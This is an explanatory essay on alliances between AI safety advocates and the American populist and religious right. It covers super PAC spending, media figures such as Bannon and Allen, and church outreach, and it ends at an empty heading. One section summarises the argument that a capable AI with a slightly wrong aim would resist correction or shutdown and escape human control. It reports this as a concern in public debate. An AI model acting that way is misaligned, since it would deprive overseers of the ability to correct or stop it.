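# Alliances between AI safety advocates and the religious and populist right

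## The groups involved and what each wants

AI safety advocates are people and organisations whose main concern is that advanced AI could escape human control or cause mass harm. Since 2025 some of them have worked with right-wing populists, religious conservatives and Republican state officials in the United States who oppose AI companies for their own reasons. Nearly all of these alliances, and nearly all of the evidence about them, are American. Much of the evidence is a poor guide to other countries because it depends on features of American politics, such as strong state governments and unlimited election spending by outside groups.

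The safety movement's wealthy donors first spent a decade and hundreds of millions of dollars trying to persuade elite institutions, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*. That effort put people into AI labs, universities, think tanks and the federal government, but did much less to change public opinion. The Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing veterans who now work on AI safety, found that the public ranks human extinction last among its worries about AI, below lost jobs and damage to human relationships. Advocates who want mass support therefore have a reason to seek it among people with other complaints about AI.

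### The safety argument

In its plainest form the argument has four steps:

1. AI companies are trying to build systems more capable than people.
2. Nobody knows how to control such systems reliably.
3. Competition keeps any one company or country from being careful on its own.
4. So governments must slow the work down or supervise it.

The companies openly state that they aim to build AI general enough to do anything a human can do. *The Problem*, by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit that has studied the control problem for two decades, starts from that goal and adds that progress is unlikely to stop there. The program AlphaGo Zero learned Go from scratch and could beat any human player within three days, and MIRI expects something similar in every field. The result is usually called superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms humans at essentially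 all cognitive tasks.

The claim about control rests on how engineers make these systems. They write a learning procedure, rather than a goal, and run it on a great deal of data. The result is a network whose inner workings they mostly cannot read, which is why MIRI describes AIs as "grown" rather than designed. Training can reward behaviour that looks right, but it can't confirm what the system is aiming at. MIRI compares this to evolution, which selected humans for passing on their genes and gave them a taste for sugar. That taste was a good guide to nutrition until people invented junk food. A very capable system with a slightly wrong aim would also tend to resist correction, even without malice or a survival instinct, because being switched off or retrained would stop it from reaching that aim.

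People who accept all this disagree widely about how likely disaster is. MIRI's research leaders put the chance of extinction above 90% if governments do nothing drastic. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the most cited scientists in AI, has called 10% within twenty years a reasonable number, and on another occasion said the risk was more than 50%.

People inside the AI industry have described the pressure to compete. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which says that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, one of the competing companies, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that a commercial "race to the bottom" makes the risks more acute.

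The remedies differ a lot in strength. The employees asked only that the US government support an international effort to develop the tools for a deliberate slowdown. MIRI wants a treaty, and the draft described in its *Summary* would forbid any training run above 10^24 computing operations. By 2025, developers had already trained about 30 models on more than ten times that amount.

Critics mostly attack the claim about control. Kraus (2025) made the objection in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, a review of a book by MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported in April 2026 that most experts saw no scientific support for claims of imminent danger to the whole species. Three months later, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, among others, signed *Pacing the Frontier*, which describes a "real risk" that capabilities will outrun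 anyone's ability to understand or control them. That is a much weaker claim than predicting extinction, but it is no longer plausible to treat the worry about control as a fringe position.

### What the allies want

The allies all have reasons to distrust AI companies that don't depend on this argument. *How AI Is Splitting the Right* (Nicastro, 2026) groups the religious and populist critics together as "Skeptics", but their reasons differ enough to discuss separately.

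The populist right consists of conservatives who set ordinary people and the nation against elites, large companies and international institutions. Steve Bannon, the former Trump strategist who hosts the *War Room* podcast, is the best-known example, and Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri has made opposition to AI a growing part of his political identity. Populists object that a tiny, unaccountable group is gaining enormous power and will use it to replace American workers. Many also remember that, before 2025, Republicans spent years accusing the large technology companies of suppressing conservative speech, and a chatbot that answers everyone's questions looks like a better tool for suppressing speech than a social network. *The Right Needs AI Realism*, published in The American Conservative, warns of a layer "between citizens and reality itself", owned by a few firms. Populists are less clear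 about remedies, and Nicastro notes that their proposals on jobs are sometimes vague because the subject is uncomfortable for any Republican.

Religious conservatives, mainly evangelical Protestants and Catholics in this case, base their position on a belief about what a human being is. Brendan Steinhauser is a campaign strategist who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, a nonprofit that urges caution. He told Woolf, in *How MAGA learned to love AI safety*, that the central issue is "man's place in the cosmos." He said that God made humans in his image and that nothing should supersede them. Joe Allen, who works with Bannon on *War Room*, goes further and calls the whole enterprise blasphemous.

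There is also a more everyday version, about family and work. The New Atlantis' *The Tech–Trad Alliance* describes a Silicon Valley investor who had promised a flood of new small businesses. When asked what kind, the investor said AI replacements for call centers. The essay responds with the example of a single mother who works in a call center, who needs a job now and for whom work is also a source of dignity.

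Religious people who are uneasy about AI don't always want to restrain it. Some Christian ministers who wrote to the White House in May 2025 asked for an AI revolution "accelerating responsibly" and said they did not want it to slow.

State officials are mostly concerned with who gets to make the rules. In 2025 Congress considered a moratorium that would have stopped states from enforcing AI laws for ten years. Angela Paxton, a Republican state senator in Texas, told Woolf that it would have undone protections for children that the Texas legislature had just passed, and that the legislature would not sit again for two years. Seventeen Republican governors also objected in a letter, in which they praised President Trump's vision of "American AI dominance" but opposed losing the power to protect their own citizens. MIRI opposed the same moratorium, though its position is otherwise very far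 from theirs.

These motives matter because each group could get what it wants separately. A law that keeps children away from companion chatbots would satisfy many parents and pastors, and most governors would be satisfied if Congress left the states alone. Neither outcome would affect the training of a superintelligence. The allies accept some form of government action without necessarily accepting safety advocates' reasons for it, so an advocate who counts them as converts is probably mistaken.

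### The split with the tech right

The tech right, also part of the Republican coalition, is these groups' strongest opponent. Its members are investors, founders and officials who want AI built fast with little regulation. Prominent members include Marc Andreessen of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead adviser on AI and cryptocurrency.

For a while, an alliance between the tech right and social conservatives looked possible. In February 2025 Katherine Boyle, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, proposed a "Tech–Family Alliance". She argued that technology could help parents work from home and give every child a patient tutor, and that both camps opposed an overgrown state. The New Atlantis declared the alliance dead in the summer of 2026, arguing that the tech right sets the administration's policy and social conservatives have gained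 little for their votes. Personal relations are also cool. When the pope asked for moral seriousness about AI, Marc Andreessen replied with a mocking meme, according to Chronicles' *MAGA's Transhumanist Tension*.

The tech right has a case, which Gage (2026) outlines fairly in *The AI factions*. The tech right argues that AI will bring abundance, and that regulation helps China and protects established firms, which can afford lawyers. It therefore wants one federal law to replace the patchwork of state laws, an approach called preemption.

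I think the point about China is the strongest, because it starts from the same fact as the safety argument. If rivals will not slow down, slowing down alone gives up the lead and may not improve safety. Safety advocates conclude that the rivals need an agreement, while the tech right concludes that America needs to win. The reply in The New Atlantis is that this race, unlike the race to the moon, has no finish line, so "winning" can justify endless spending.

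The current call for one national rulebook is weaker. Transformer's *How to buy an AI ‘grassroots’ movement* examined Build American AI, an industry-funded campaign for a national standard, and found that neither it nor its affiliates had ever specified concretely what the standard should contain, though they had supported efforts to overturn the state laws.

### The money

Both sides have taken the dispute into elections through super PACs, committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums as long as they don't coordinate with a candidate. Leading the Future, the main pro-industry network, started in August 2025. Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and Anna Brockman gave another $25 million. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) traces the network's method to Fairshake, a cryptocurrency super PAC that built a very large fund, punished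 candidates who favoured regulation, and rewarded allies in both parties. Leading the Future has separate arms for Democrats and Republicans. It also gave at least $500,000 to Build American AI, which spent about that much on advertisements to collect the names of some 500,000 supporters, whom it described as "grassroots".

The rival network, Public First, favours tighter rules. Anthropic has given $40 million to its nonprofit arm, on condition that none of it goes to elections, and Amodei has personally given $1 million. The two networks together spent $50.7 million in the 2026 primaries. They spent $21.3 million of that on a single Democratic contest in New York, supporting or opposing Alex Bores, a state legislator who had sponsored an AI safety law.

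The November elections went badly for the industry. By Gage's count, Leading the Future entered three competitive races and lost them all. The Democrats backed by Public First won, but most of its Republicans lost, and Gage concludes that backing Republicans who share populist worries about technology companies did not work. I would not read much into that, because Democrats flipped more than 40 House seats and Republicans in close races were losing whatever their views on AI.

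Labels in this area need some care because sources can describe the same group differently. Gage describes the Alliance for a Better Future, a conservative group, as pro-AI and allied with Leading the Future. Nicastro calls it a socially conservative policy group and quotes one of its advisers to illustrate the Skeptics' view.

### Degrees of cooperation

"Alliance" is a loose word for what these groups do together, and it covers at least three degrees of cooperation.

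The loosest form of alliance is taking the same position by coincidence. When the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium in July 2025, its opponents ranged from Bernie Sanders to Steve Bannon. People can agree in this way without speaking to each other or having to defend each other's reasons.

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an AI safety nonprofit, published a call to prohibit superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it is safe and strong public support for building it. Bloomberg Government's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reports that Bannon, Hinton and Prince Harry all signed. Signatories commit to a shared statement and to being publicly associated with each other, but they keep their own organisations and their own reasons for signing.

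The closest form of alliance is sharing money or staff. Public First pays for Republican campaigns through a committee named Defending Our Values, and an AI safety organisation started Humans First, a conservative campaign group. Such ties make it fair to ask whose views these groups represent.

### What an alliance can gain and lose

Closer cooperation should bring larger benefits and larger risks. The benefit advocates mention most is bipartisan cover, the protection a politician or cause gains when people from the other party publicly hold the same position. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman, and Chris Stewart, a former Republican congressman, founded Public First Action together. In Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million*, Carson offers candidates this cover, saying that "no elected official will stand alone when they back AI safeguards".

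People and groups can lose credibility, support or access because of who their allies are. Public First faces this risk because it presents its work as a fight against "Big Tech", but its only disclosed donor when Transformer looked into it in 2026 was Anthropic, then worth $380 billion. The industry's super PACs already accuse safety advocates of promoting rules that would favour Anthropic. A populist who accepts Public First's help risks being accused of working for one AI company against the others. Democrats may also stop listening to a scientist who signs a statement alongside Bannon.

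Message distortion occurs when an ally retells an argument and changes its content as well as its wording. In September 2026, Allen debated the investor Joe Lonsdale before a hard-right audience in Dallas. Smith (2026), in *AI loses a Dallas debate*, quotes Allen describing data centers as an incubator for "algorithmic immigrants" who had broken out and invaded other companies. In the safety argument, the danger comes from the way American companies train their own systems. Allen's image turns it into an invasion by outsiders, even if it is read as a metaphor for loss of control. A listener who took the image seriously would want a stronger border and would have no particular reason to want anyone to supervise the training.

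All of these effects are plausible in theory, but their size in practice has to be judged from the cases, starting with the media where Bannon and Allen have their audience.

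## What populist-right media say about AI

Steve Bannon started *War Room* in October 2019 and records it in a basement studio near the US Capitol, for four hours every weekday and two on Saturdays. An encyclopedia entry, *War Room (podcast)*, reports that the show regularly ranks among the top ten political podcasts in the United States. This ranking gives only a rough idea of how many people hear the segments on AI.

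Joe Allen, formerly the "transhumanism editor" of Steve Bannon's programme *War Room*, made AI one of its regular subjects. Allen set up lighting and sound for concerts until the pandemic ended that work. He then travelled and wrote about the dangers of technology for The Federalist and similar outlets. Bannon told Gold, in *This anti-AI evangelist is growing more popular*, that Allen's training in theology and Southern manner suited him to working-class and lower-middle-class listeners.

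*War Room* covers AI alongside the day's other news. The April 2026 episode *Confusion Over 10 Point Plan* covered NATO, the war with Iran, and a new Anthropic model that could hack as well as the best humans. Allen called the model "the ultimate cyber weapon" and then "a non-human mind that excels at hacking". Bannon said that it had taught itself. This is imprecise, since Anthropic ran the training, but it is close to MIRI's point that engineers grow these systems rather than design them. In another episode from the Iran campaign, Allen discussed how AI shortens the time for military decisions and when machines might match human abilities in general.

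Bannon blames the owners of the AI companies. At an event in Washington on 15 September 2026, Bannon and Bernie Sanders each warned of potentially catastrophic risks and accused AI billionaires of moving too fast. *AI Fears pair Bernie with Bannon* (Shepard and Birnbaum, 2026) reports that the two men disagreed about the remedy. Sanders wanted Congress to act, while Bannon preferred executive action by President Trump because legislation would be "enormously complicated and take a while". Executive action would be quicker, but it depends on persuading Trump, and a later president could cancel it just as quickly.

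### Joe Allen's case against transhumanism

Transhumanists hold that people should use technology to go beyond their biological limits, for example by connecting their brains to computers. Allen (2023) attacks this idea in *Dark Aeon*, a 504-page book published by War Room Books with a foreword by Bannon. Allen defines transhumanism as "the great merger of humankind" with the machine. He presents AI as part of a long story about elites who force technology on everyone else, which also includes compulsory mRNA vaccines and Elon Musk. He blames "globalists" from Silicon Valley to China. Readers who already resented the vaccine mandates would find it easy to see AI as part of the same story.

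Part of the case is religious. Allen, who describes himself as a heterodox Christian, told Woolf that the people building AI intend to make an image of the human mind and then something greater, "a de facto God". He thinks this should disturb a committed atheist too.

The rest of the case is about dependence on AI. In a speech at a Dallas church in March 2026, Allen objected, according to Gold, to treating AI as a god that knows better than people what is good and true, rather than as a tool. He said he did not oppose modern technology as such. In his view, AI can do harm without rebelling, because people come to rely on it for information and judgement and their own abilities weaken. He expects this to end in an "inverse singularity" where human intellect and creativity collapse. He worries most about children, whose schooling and friendships increasingly take place on screens.

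Allen also criticizes the right. The Polish newspaper Rzeczpospolita's *„Dolina Krzemowa buduje cyfrowego Antychrysta”. Kaznodzieja straszy AI* (2026) describes an interview in which he argued that transhumanism has a capitalist, right-wing form as well as a progressive one. His examples were Peter Thiel, who funds a sports contest that allows performance-enhancing drugs, and Musk. According to Allen, Musk charms conservatives with patriotism while his company Neuralink works towards altering human brains on a large scale. Both men have backed Trump, which makes them awkward targets for someone with Allen's audience.

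Allen openly disagrees with people who predict extinction, whom he calls "doomers". He told Transformer, for *The Jan 6 organizer getting conservatives riled up about AI*, that he was never convinced AI would lead to collective ruin. He thought their warnings were exaggerated, but that they overlapped with some of his own concerns and could support a social movement, so he helped set up Humans First, which he later left.

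The disagreement is about more than the odds of disaster. If engineers learned to control superintelligence perfectly, many safety advocates would drop their main objection, but Allen's would become more urgent because people would trust an obedient, reliable machine to run their lives. If AI progress stalled at its present level, fears of extinction would fade, but chatbots would still be teaching children.

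On stage Allen doesn't always keep to this distinction, and a casual listener could easily take him for a doomer. One of his slides at the Dallas church showed the faces of AI executives on the tentacles of the Shoggoth, a monster from H. P. Lovecraft's fiction. AI researchers use the creature as a metaphor for systems whose inner workings they can't see. His "algorithmic immigrants" in the Dallas debate were also machines out of control. Other people take his work further than he does. Academy of Ideas' *The Darkside of AI* (2025), a video essay, quotes the definition from *Dark Aeon* while arguing that AI could end in human extinction or a technological dystopia.

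Allen's proposed remedies have grown in scale. *Dark Aeon* ends with a list of 55 ways to stay human, such as buying a flip phone and greeting the neighbours. By the time of the Dallas debate, Smith reports, Allen was saying that the only solution was intervention by "big daddy gummint". Allen used the joking name to acknowledge how odd this sounds from a populist.

### Tucker Carlson

Tucker Carlson, the former Fox News host, has covered AI by interviewing people who build it or invest in it. In September 2025 he interviewed Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. The transcript, The Singju Post's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's Interview on Tucker Carlson Show* (2025), opens with Carlson saying that AI systems seem to reason, make independent judgements and produce results that nobody programmed. He asked Altman whether they were alive. Altman said no, because they do nothing until someone asks and have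 no sense of agency.

Carlson is right that AI can produce results nobody programmed, and the safety argument about control starts from the same fact. But that argument doesn't require the machine to be alive, because a system with no inner life could still pursue the wrong aim competently. Altman's answer offers little reassurance on this point, since it fits a chatbot better than an agent, a program that carries out long tasks on its own.

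The following spring, Carlson debated the investor Kevin O'Leary for two hours in The Tucker Carlson Show's *Tucker vs Kevin O'Leary on the Dystopian AI Future* (2026). Carlson challenged him over a data center project in Utah that would use more power than entire states, and O'Leary defended it as necessary to compete with China. They also argued about lost jobs and surveillance. Carlson's complaints are a good reason to refuse planning permission in Utah, but they don't lead to any particular rule about what AI companies may train, or how.

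### Glenn Beck and the safety researchers

Glenn Beck, the radio host who founded Blaze Media, is much closer to the safety advocates. He has warned about an AI takeover for years, and he interviewed Max Tegmark, the MIT physicist who leads the Future of Life Institute, at length. Blaze Media's *MIT professor's 4 critical steps to stop AI from hijacking humanity* (2025) summarises the interview. Beck said that Sam Altman "believes he's creating God" and asked how anyone could stop it.

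Tegmark rejected the claim that superintelligence is inevitable, calling it the industry's "number one psy-op trick". He pointed out that human cloning is technically feasible but became so stigmatised that it never happened. He called the contest with China a "suicide race" and argued that neither government would knowingly build something that took away its power. Drug companies could sell almost anything, he said, until disasters such as thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects, led governments to set safety standards. He argued that exempting AI companies from such standards would be "corporate welfare". He urged listeners to speak up, saying that fewer than 5% of Americans want a race to superintelligence.

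Beck's audience heard nearly all of the safety argument, though in words like "psy-op" and "corporate welfare" that are more typical of his listeners than of academic physicists. Beck told them that losing control of the technology would be "the end of humanity" and asked them to sign the institute's petition, as he already had. Blaze Media describes the petition as a way to hold developers accountable, which is much milder than the prohibition the institute's call demands.

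The only real change is that Tegmark told Beck's listeners self-interest would hold both countries back, whereas the usual argument is that it will keep them racing. This more hopeful argument works only if both governments believe that superintelligence would escape their control, because a government that expected to keep control would still have good reason to race.

Tegmark has also appeared on *War Room* with Bannon and Allen. Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, was blunter on *TAC Right Now*, a programme from the magazine The American Conservative. He told two of its staff that the leading companies are on track to build machines smarter than any human at every mental task, and that succeeding would probably end humanity.

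### Outlets that reject the danger

Other outlets with much the same readership treat the warnings as a fraud. On 14 September 2026, after Trump dismissed the warnings on social media, the conservative news site WND ran a story by Joe Kovacs. Its headline said that Trump "shatters apocalyptic A.I. fears as a scam" and compared them to the "Russia collusion" and impeachment "hoaxes". Readers who followed those earlier disputes already believe that Trump's enemies invent emergencies, so the comparison persuades them without any discussion of AI.

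The Conservative Treehouse, a pro-Trump blog whose main author writes as Sundance, went further on the same day. In *President Trump Notes AI is Being Politicized*, Sundance (2026) accused Barack Obama, Elon Musk and Dario Amodei of seeking "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to restrain. Sundance also predicted an "October surprise" before the midterm elections, writing that someone had probably already built an AI virus and broken into a target such as a bank or the power grid. They would activate the virus within weeks, Sundance wrote, so that Democrats and AI executives could blame Trump and demand bigger government.

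Sundance offers no evidence for the plot. In the same post, Sundance expects AI companies to pay for any disaster their systems cause, because they lack the legal shield that protects websites from liability for what users post. This counts against the plot, since a company that helped stage a disaster would be taking an enormous risk.

Sundance still thinks AI could bring down a banking system and perhaps injure people, but expects humans to give the order. This is a problem for safety advocates who hope a serious accident would change minds, because Sundance's readers could conclude that someone ordered it, and a worse accident would fit the prediction better.

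The new-right writer Curtis Yarvin dismissed the danger in a less conspiratorial way. He told the Dallas event where Allen debated that Silicon Valley's engineers were merely "high on their own supply". On that view, the people giving the warnings are sincere because they have come to believe their own advertising.

Trump's opinion probably matters more to this audience than any of these arguments. Allen told Woolf in 2025 that people look to politicians for signals about what to think. When Bannon appeared with Sanders and asked for executive action from Trump, the president's supporters had read in WND and Conservative Treehouse the day before that the whole thing was a hoax.

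### The four steps compared

The table compares the main speakers' views with the four steps of the safety argument. "Unclear" means the broadcasts described above don't make the speaker's view clear.

| Speaker | Companies are trying to build AI more capable than people | Nobody can control it reliably | Competition prevents caution | Governments must slow or supervise the work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
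| Allen | Accepts, and calls the result a false god | Accepts in part; doubts collective ruin | Replaces it with transhumanist belief | Accepts |
| Bannon | Accepts | Accepts that the risk may be catastrophic | Replaces it with the haste and power of billionaires | Accepts; prefers action by Trump |
| Carlson | Asks whether AI is already alive | Unclear | Unclear; his opponent used it as a reason to build | Unclear |
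| Beck | Accepts | Accepts | Stresses Altman's ambition | Accepts |
| Sundance | Unclear; accepts that AI can do great damage | Rejects; people would direct the attack | Replaces it with collusion between companies and politicians | Rejects |

Populist-right media convey the safety argument's step about competition least well. Nearly everyone who discusses motives replaces it with an account of bad people. They have some grounds for this. In a 2017 essay, "The Merge", Altman described the fusion of humans and machines as a necessary step and wrote that people would "design our own descendants", which is close to what Allen means by transhumanism. But in the safety argument, competition would push decent executives to race too. A company run by devout Christians would escape Allen's charge of idolatry but would still have to keep up with its rivals. People who blame the character of a few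 billionaires may be satisfied when those billionaires leave or start saying the right things.

Support for government action is also less secure than it looks. *Dark Aeon* itself warns that rulers could use the fear of deadly AI to restrict freedom and impose a technocratic system, which is roughly what Sundance accuses Obama and Amodei of planning. By 2026 Allen had decided that the companies were the more urgent threat. A listener who shares his distrust of both could reasonably decide that the government was, especially with Trump taking that side.

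## Outreach to churches and religious conservatives

Joe Allen speaks in churches but does not represent any church. The Southern Baptist Convention, the largest Protestant denomination in the United States, took a position on AI well before safety groups began courting clergy. In April 2019 its policy arm, the Ethics & Religious Liberty Commission, issued a statement of principles signed by more than 70 evangelical leaders. Christianity Today (2019) reported that Russell Moore, who then led the commission, said no issues kept him awake at night like technology and AI.

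In June 2023 delegates to the Southern Baptist Convention's annual meeting called for "the utmost care and discernment" in developing and using AI. According to Baptist Standard's *SBC adopts resolution on AI and emerging technologies*, they affirmed that only God can create life, but also welcomed "unprecedented opportunities for advancement". A former head of the commission explained in The Christian Post (2023) that such resolutions don't bind individual Southern Baptists but do show the denomination's consensus. The consensus on AI was mild, since almost any AI company would claim to be taking the utmost care already.

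Other denominations have written mostly about everyday use of AI. Juicy Ecumenism's *AI* (2025), a survey of their responses, mentions a Lutheran magazine series with guidance for parents and children, and a Presbyterian infographic on how AI will "augment" church leaders.

### The ministers' letter of May 2025

The Future of Life Institute, Max Tegmark's organisation, raised the subject of superintelligence with religious leaders. Its *Perspectives of Traditional Religions on Positive AI Futures* lists workshops in Cambridge and at the Museum of the Bible in Washington in July 2024. That October, Tegmark told a forum at the Vatican that the Catholic Church should draw a clear line between helpful AI tools and the "hubristic pursuit of a digital god".

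On 21 May 2025 Tegmark joined a panel at the Catholic University of America with the Reverend Johnnie Moore, who runs a public relations firm and had advised Trump's first campaign on evangelicals. Moore launched an open letter to Trump there. Samuel Rodriguez, who leads a large association of Hispanic churches, and Doug Clay, the head of the Assemblies of God, signed it with him. Perrigo reported in *With Letter to Trump, Evangelical Leaders Join the AI Debate* that the institute's representatives passed the letter to journalists.

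Most of the letter would have pleased the tech right. In the full text, which the Future of Life Institute published as *Christianity in the Age of AI* (2025), the ministers told Trump that he led the world "by Divine Providence". They did not want AI to slow down, and they wrote of the race: "There is no alternative. We must win." They mainly asked for an advisory council, or an existing body with new authority, in which religious people and ethicists would consider what AI should do as well as what it can do. They did not ask for a treaty or a limit on training.

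In one sentence that goes much further, the ministers said they wanted tools that cure diseases, "but not autonomous smarter-than-human machines that nobody knows how to control". Anyone who agrees, and also believes that nobody knows how to control such machines, would have to conclude that companies must stop before they build one. The ministers didn't draw this conclusion. They offered no test for whether a machine is controllable, and no advice for a president who finds that winning the race requires building one that isn't. Their insistence on winning rules out a unilateral pause, and they never mentioned a pause agreed with rival countries.

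When the institute later invited religious groups to apply for grants, it quoted this sentence as an example of a moral "red line" and left out the demand to win. The quotation is accurate, but a reader who saw only that would think the ministers opposed the race. Evidently, safety advocates can also distort an ally's argument when they retell it.

At least one signatory had a different worry. Jeff Grenell, who trains pastors, told Woolf that AI was replacing critical thought. He lets his students use it to write an outline but not a manuscript.

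### Grants and programmes for clergy

The Future of Life Institute has since paid religious groups directly. Its *Request for Proposals on religious projects* offered up to $1.5 million in grants of $30,000 to $300,000, with a deadline in February 2026. Applicants had to propose red lines of their own choosing and could not spend the money on lobbying or political candidates.

Sixteen projects won, from several continents and most major religions, so the programme reaches well beyond the American right. The American winners include The Gospel Coalition, a leading evangelical website, and New Polity, a Catholic media organisation that planned an event in Washington. Wheaton College, an evangelical institution, will write a curriculum for pastors on the dangers of "social AI". None of the sixteen published summaries mentions superintelligence or loss of control. The summaries are only a sentence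 or two long, but they suggest much of the money will pay for teaching about the AI people already use.

The Future of Life Institute also gave $174,000 to Organized Intelligence, a Latter-day Saint initiative, according to its *Faith Matters Foundation* (2026). The institute also funds teaching materials, which the Institute for Security and Technology's *Religious Voices and Responsible AI* describes as a pilot for evangelical churches in Southern California and mosques on the West Coast.

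The Alliance for Secure AI, Brendan Steinhauser's group, runs a programme for pastors called *Faith Leaders for Secure AI*. It offers a handbook with sermon ideas, an eight-week study course called "Creatures at the Threshold", and an introductory call on 23 June 2026. The group tells pastors that they need no technical knowledge and that joining does not commit them to any public statement or policy. These terms make it easy to recruit pastors, but they also make membership weak evidence of support for any particular law.

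Michael Grayston, the Texas pastor whom the alliance presents as the programme's founding voice, had led a discussion of AI at his church in November 2025. He told Chow (2025), in *How Christian Leaders Are Challenging the AI Boom*, that he feared teenagers would confide in AI companions and become increasingly isolated.

AI safety groups want the support of clergy because clergy can reach politicians the groups can't. Chris MacKenzie of Americans for Responsible Innovation, a nonprofit focused on AI safety, told Chow that some members of Congress, especially on the right, "are really guided by their faith". The grants leave this outreach open to a charge of astroturfing. The Southern Baptist statements are good evidence against the strongest version of that charge, because they show that evangelicals were concerned about AI before the grants, but they don't show that churches would have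 taken up superintelligence without help.

### The Institute for Family Studies

Some religious conservatives organised themselves. Michael Toscano, a Catholic, directs the technology programme at the Institute for Family Studies, a think tank that promotes marriage and family life. He and Brad Littlejohn run the Faith Family Technology network, which brings together policy writers, technologists, academics and religious leaders every week.

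Chow reports that in 2025 the network's members circulated letters against preemption and stayed in private contact with the team behind *War Room*. They also formed a working group that shaped the final text of Josh Hawley's bill on AI companions. No other religious effort described here came as close to writing law, though the bill concerns only one use of AI.

A broad coalition of religious leaders wrote to congressional leaders twice to oppose federal efforts to block state AI laws. In June, the Logos & Sofia coalition (2025), a working group of faith leaders, opposed the proposed moratorium on those laws. In November, 43 faith leaders sent a revised letter, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2025), against a new attempt at preemption. Its signatories included Toscano, the president of the National Association of Evangelicals, the founder of the conservative legal group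 Liberty Counsel and more than a dozen rabbis. Two signatories came from Faith Matters and Organized Intelligence, which the Future of Life Institute supports.

The signatories asked Congress to protect children, workers and the victims of fake pornography, and to leave states free to legislate. They didn't mention loss of control over AI, and wrote that Congress was called "neither to halt progress nor unleash chaos". Safety advocates and these leaders wanted Congress to vote the same way, but a pause in AI development would have contradicted the text the leaders signed.

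### Pope Leo XIV

Pope Leo XIV, elected in May 2025, chose his name partly because of AI. Leo XIII had responded to industrial capitalism in 1891 with *Rerum Novarum*, the encyclical (a formal teaching letter) that began modern Catholic social teaching. A month after Leo XIV's election, American bishops sent Congress their own principles on AI. USCCB's *U.S. Bishops Tell Congressional Leadership that AI Must Serve All of Humanity* lists the subjects covered, including family life, labour, warfare and the environment.

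In September 2025 Paolo Benanti, a priest who advises the Vatican on AI, led a working group there that included Tegmark and the prominent AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. The group appealed to Pope Leo for "moral red lines", including a ban on developing superintelligence.

Leo published his first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas* ("Magnificent Humanity"), in May 2026 and launched it alongside Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic. He called for robust regulation and a slowdown, and he criticised companies and governments for racing to dominate the technology, but he didn't discuss superintelligence. Transformer's *What the Pope got wrong* (2026) criticises parts of the encyclical for resembling "an AI ethics paper from 2022", concerned with biased algorithms, water use and control of data. The Vatican had already covered catastrophic risk in *Antiqua et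 Nova*, its January 2025 text on AI, so unfamiliarity with the idea doesn't explain the omission.

In *Pope Leo XIV is concerned about AI*, the safety advocate Haggstrom found Leo's defence of wage labour superficial but said he would "readily forgive" it for the sake of an alliance against big technology companies. He considered the silence on existential risk a worse flaw.

The pope therefore called for a slowdown, as the scientists wanted, but mostly for different reasons. Governments could address much of the encyclical through retraining, taxes and rules on weapons while companies kept training more capable systems. The Future of Life Institute has nevertheless built on the text. *Building Towards a Beneficial Future Together* (Vish and Khan, 2026) describes a gathering that the institute's religion team held in Washington that June to discuss the encyclical.

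Pope Leo moved closer to the safety argument in the autumn. On 28 September 2026, a reporter asked him what the United States and China should do about catastrophic risks from AI. Leo said that people should take the experts' concerns seriously and that "we can't just sit back" (Winfield, *Contradicting Trump, Pope Leo says artificial intelligence safety concerns not ‘fake news’*). Trump had called those concerns a hoax. Leo added that he was not in "panic mode" and slept at night.

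### What the theological arguments support

The most common argument starts from Genesis, where God makes humans in his own image. Russell Moore drew the usual conclusion in 2019 that because all people have dignity and worth, the church should insist that anyone using AI respect them. This supports rules against manipulating children or degrading workers, but not a ban on superintelligence, because a worth that comes from God doesn't depend on being the most intelligent thing on Earth. Steinhauser reaches a stronger conclusion only by adding that nothing should supersede humans. Anyone who accepts that premise has a reason to oppose even a perfectly controlled superintelligence, but many Christians could believe humans are made in God's image without accepting it.

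The dominion argument comes from the same chapter, in which God gives humans authority over the rest of creation. Wes Moore, the Democratic governor of Maryland, used it in November 2026 to explain why so many people hate AI. The Christian Post's *Gov. Wes Moore frames AI fears in 'biblical terms'* (2026) quotes him as saying that God gave dominion to humanity, "not to robots, not to agents". Of the arguments, this is the closest to the safety case, because a machine that escaped human control would take a role God gave to people. But it applies only to machines that escape. If engineers could reliably control a superintelligence, a believer could regard building one as an exercise of dominion. The faith leaders who wrote to Congress likewise compared AI to fire and language, and called it a tool "to be stewarded wisely".

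The charge of idolatry is harder to turn into a rule about training. The Vatican's *Antiqua et Nova*, which Perrigo quotes, warned against putting a human artifact in God's place and suggested that AI may be more seductive than older idols because it can speak, or seems to. Idolatry depends on worship, so people can commit it with an ordinary chatbot, and a superintelligence that nobody worshipped would not be an idol. The charge applies to building AI only if the builders mean to make a god, which is why Tegmark's phrase "digital god" matters. Two British ministers quoted in Evangelicals Now's *AI takeover* compare AI instead to the Tower of Babel, the biblical story of people who overreach. That comparison also condemns pride and misplaced trust, but a humbler builder could still lose control of the machine.

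Catholics have developed the argument about work most fully. Michael Baggot, a priest who teaches in Rome, told Chow that labour matters for personal growth and community ties as well as for what it produces. Money alone would therefore not make up for a lost job. This supports limits on one use of AI, replacing workers, and a government might meet the objection by reserving some jobs for people. The argument extends to superintelligence only if no such reservation could last once machines were better at nearly every cognitive task, which is an economic prediction that theology can't settle.

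### Sermons and articles in autumn 2026

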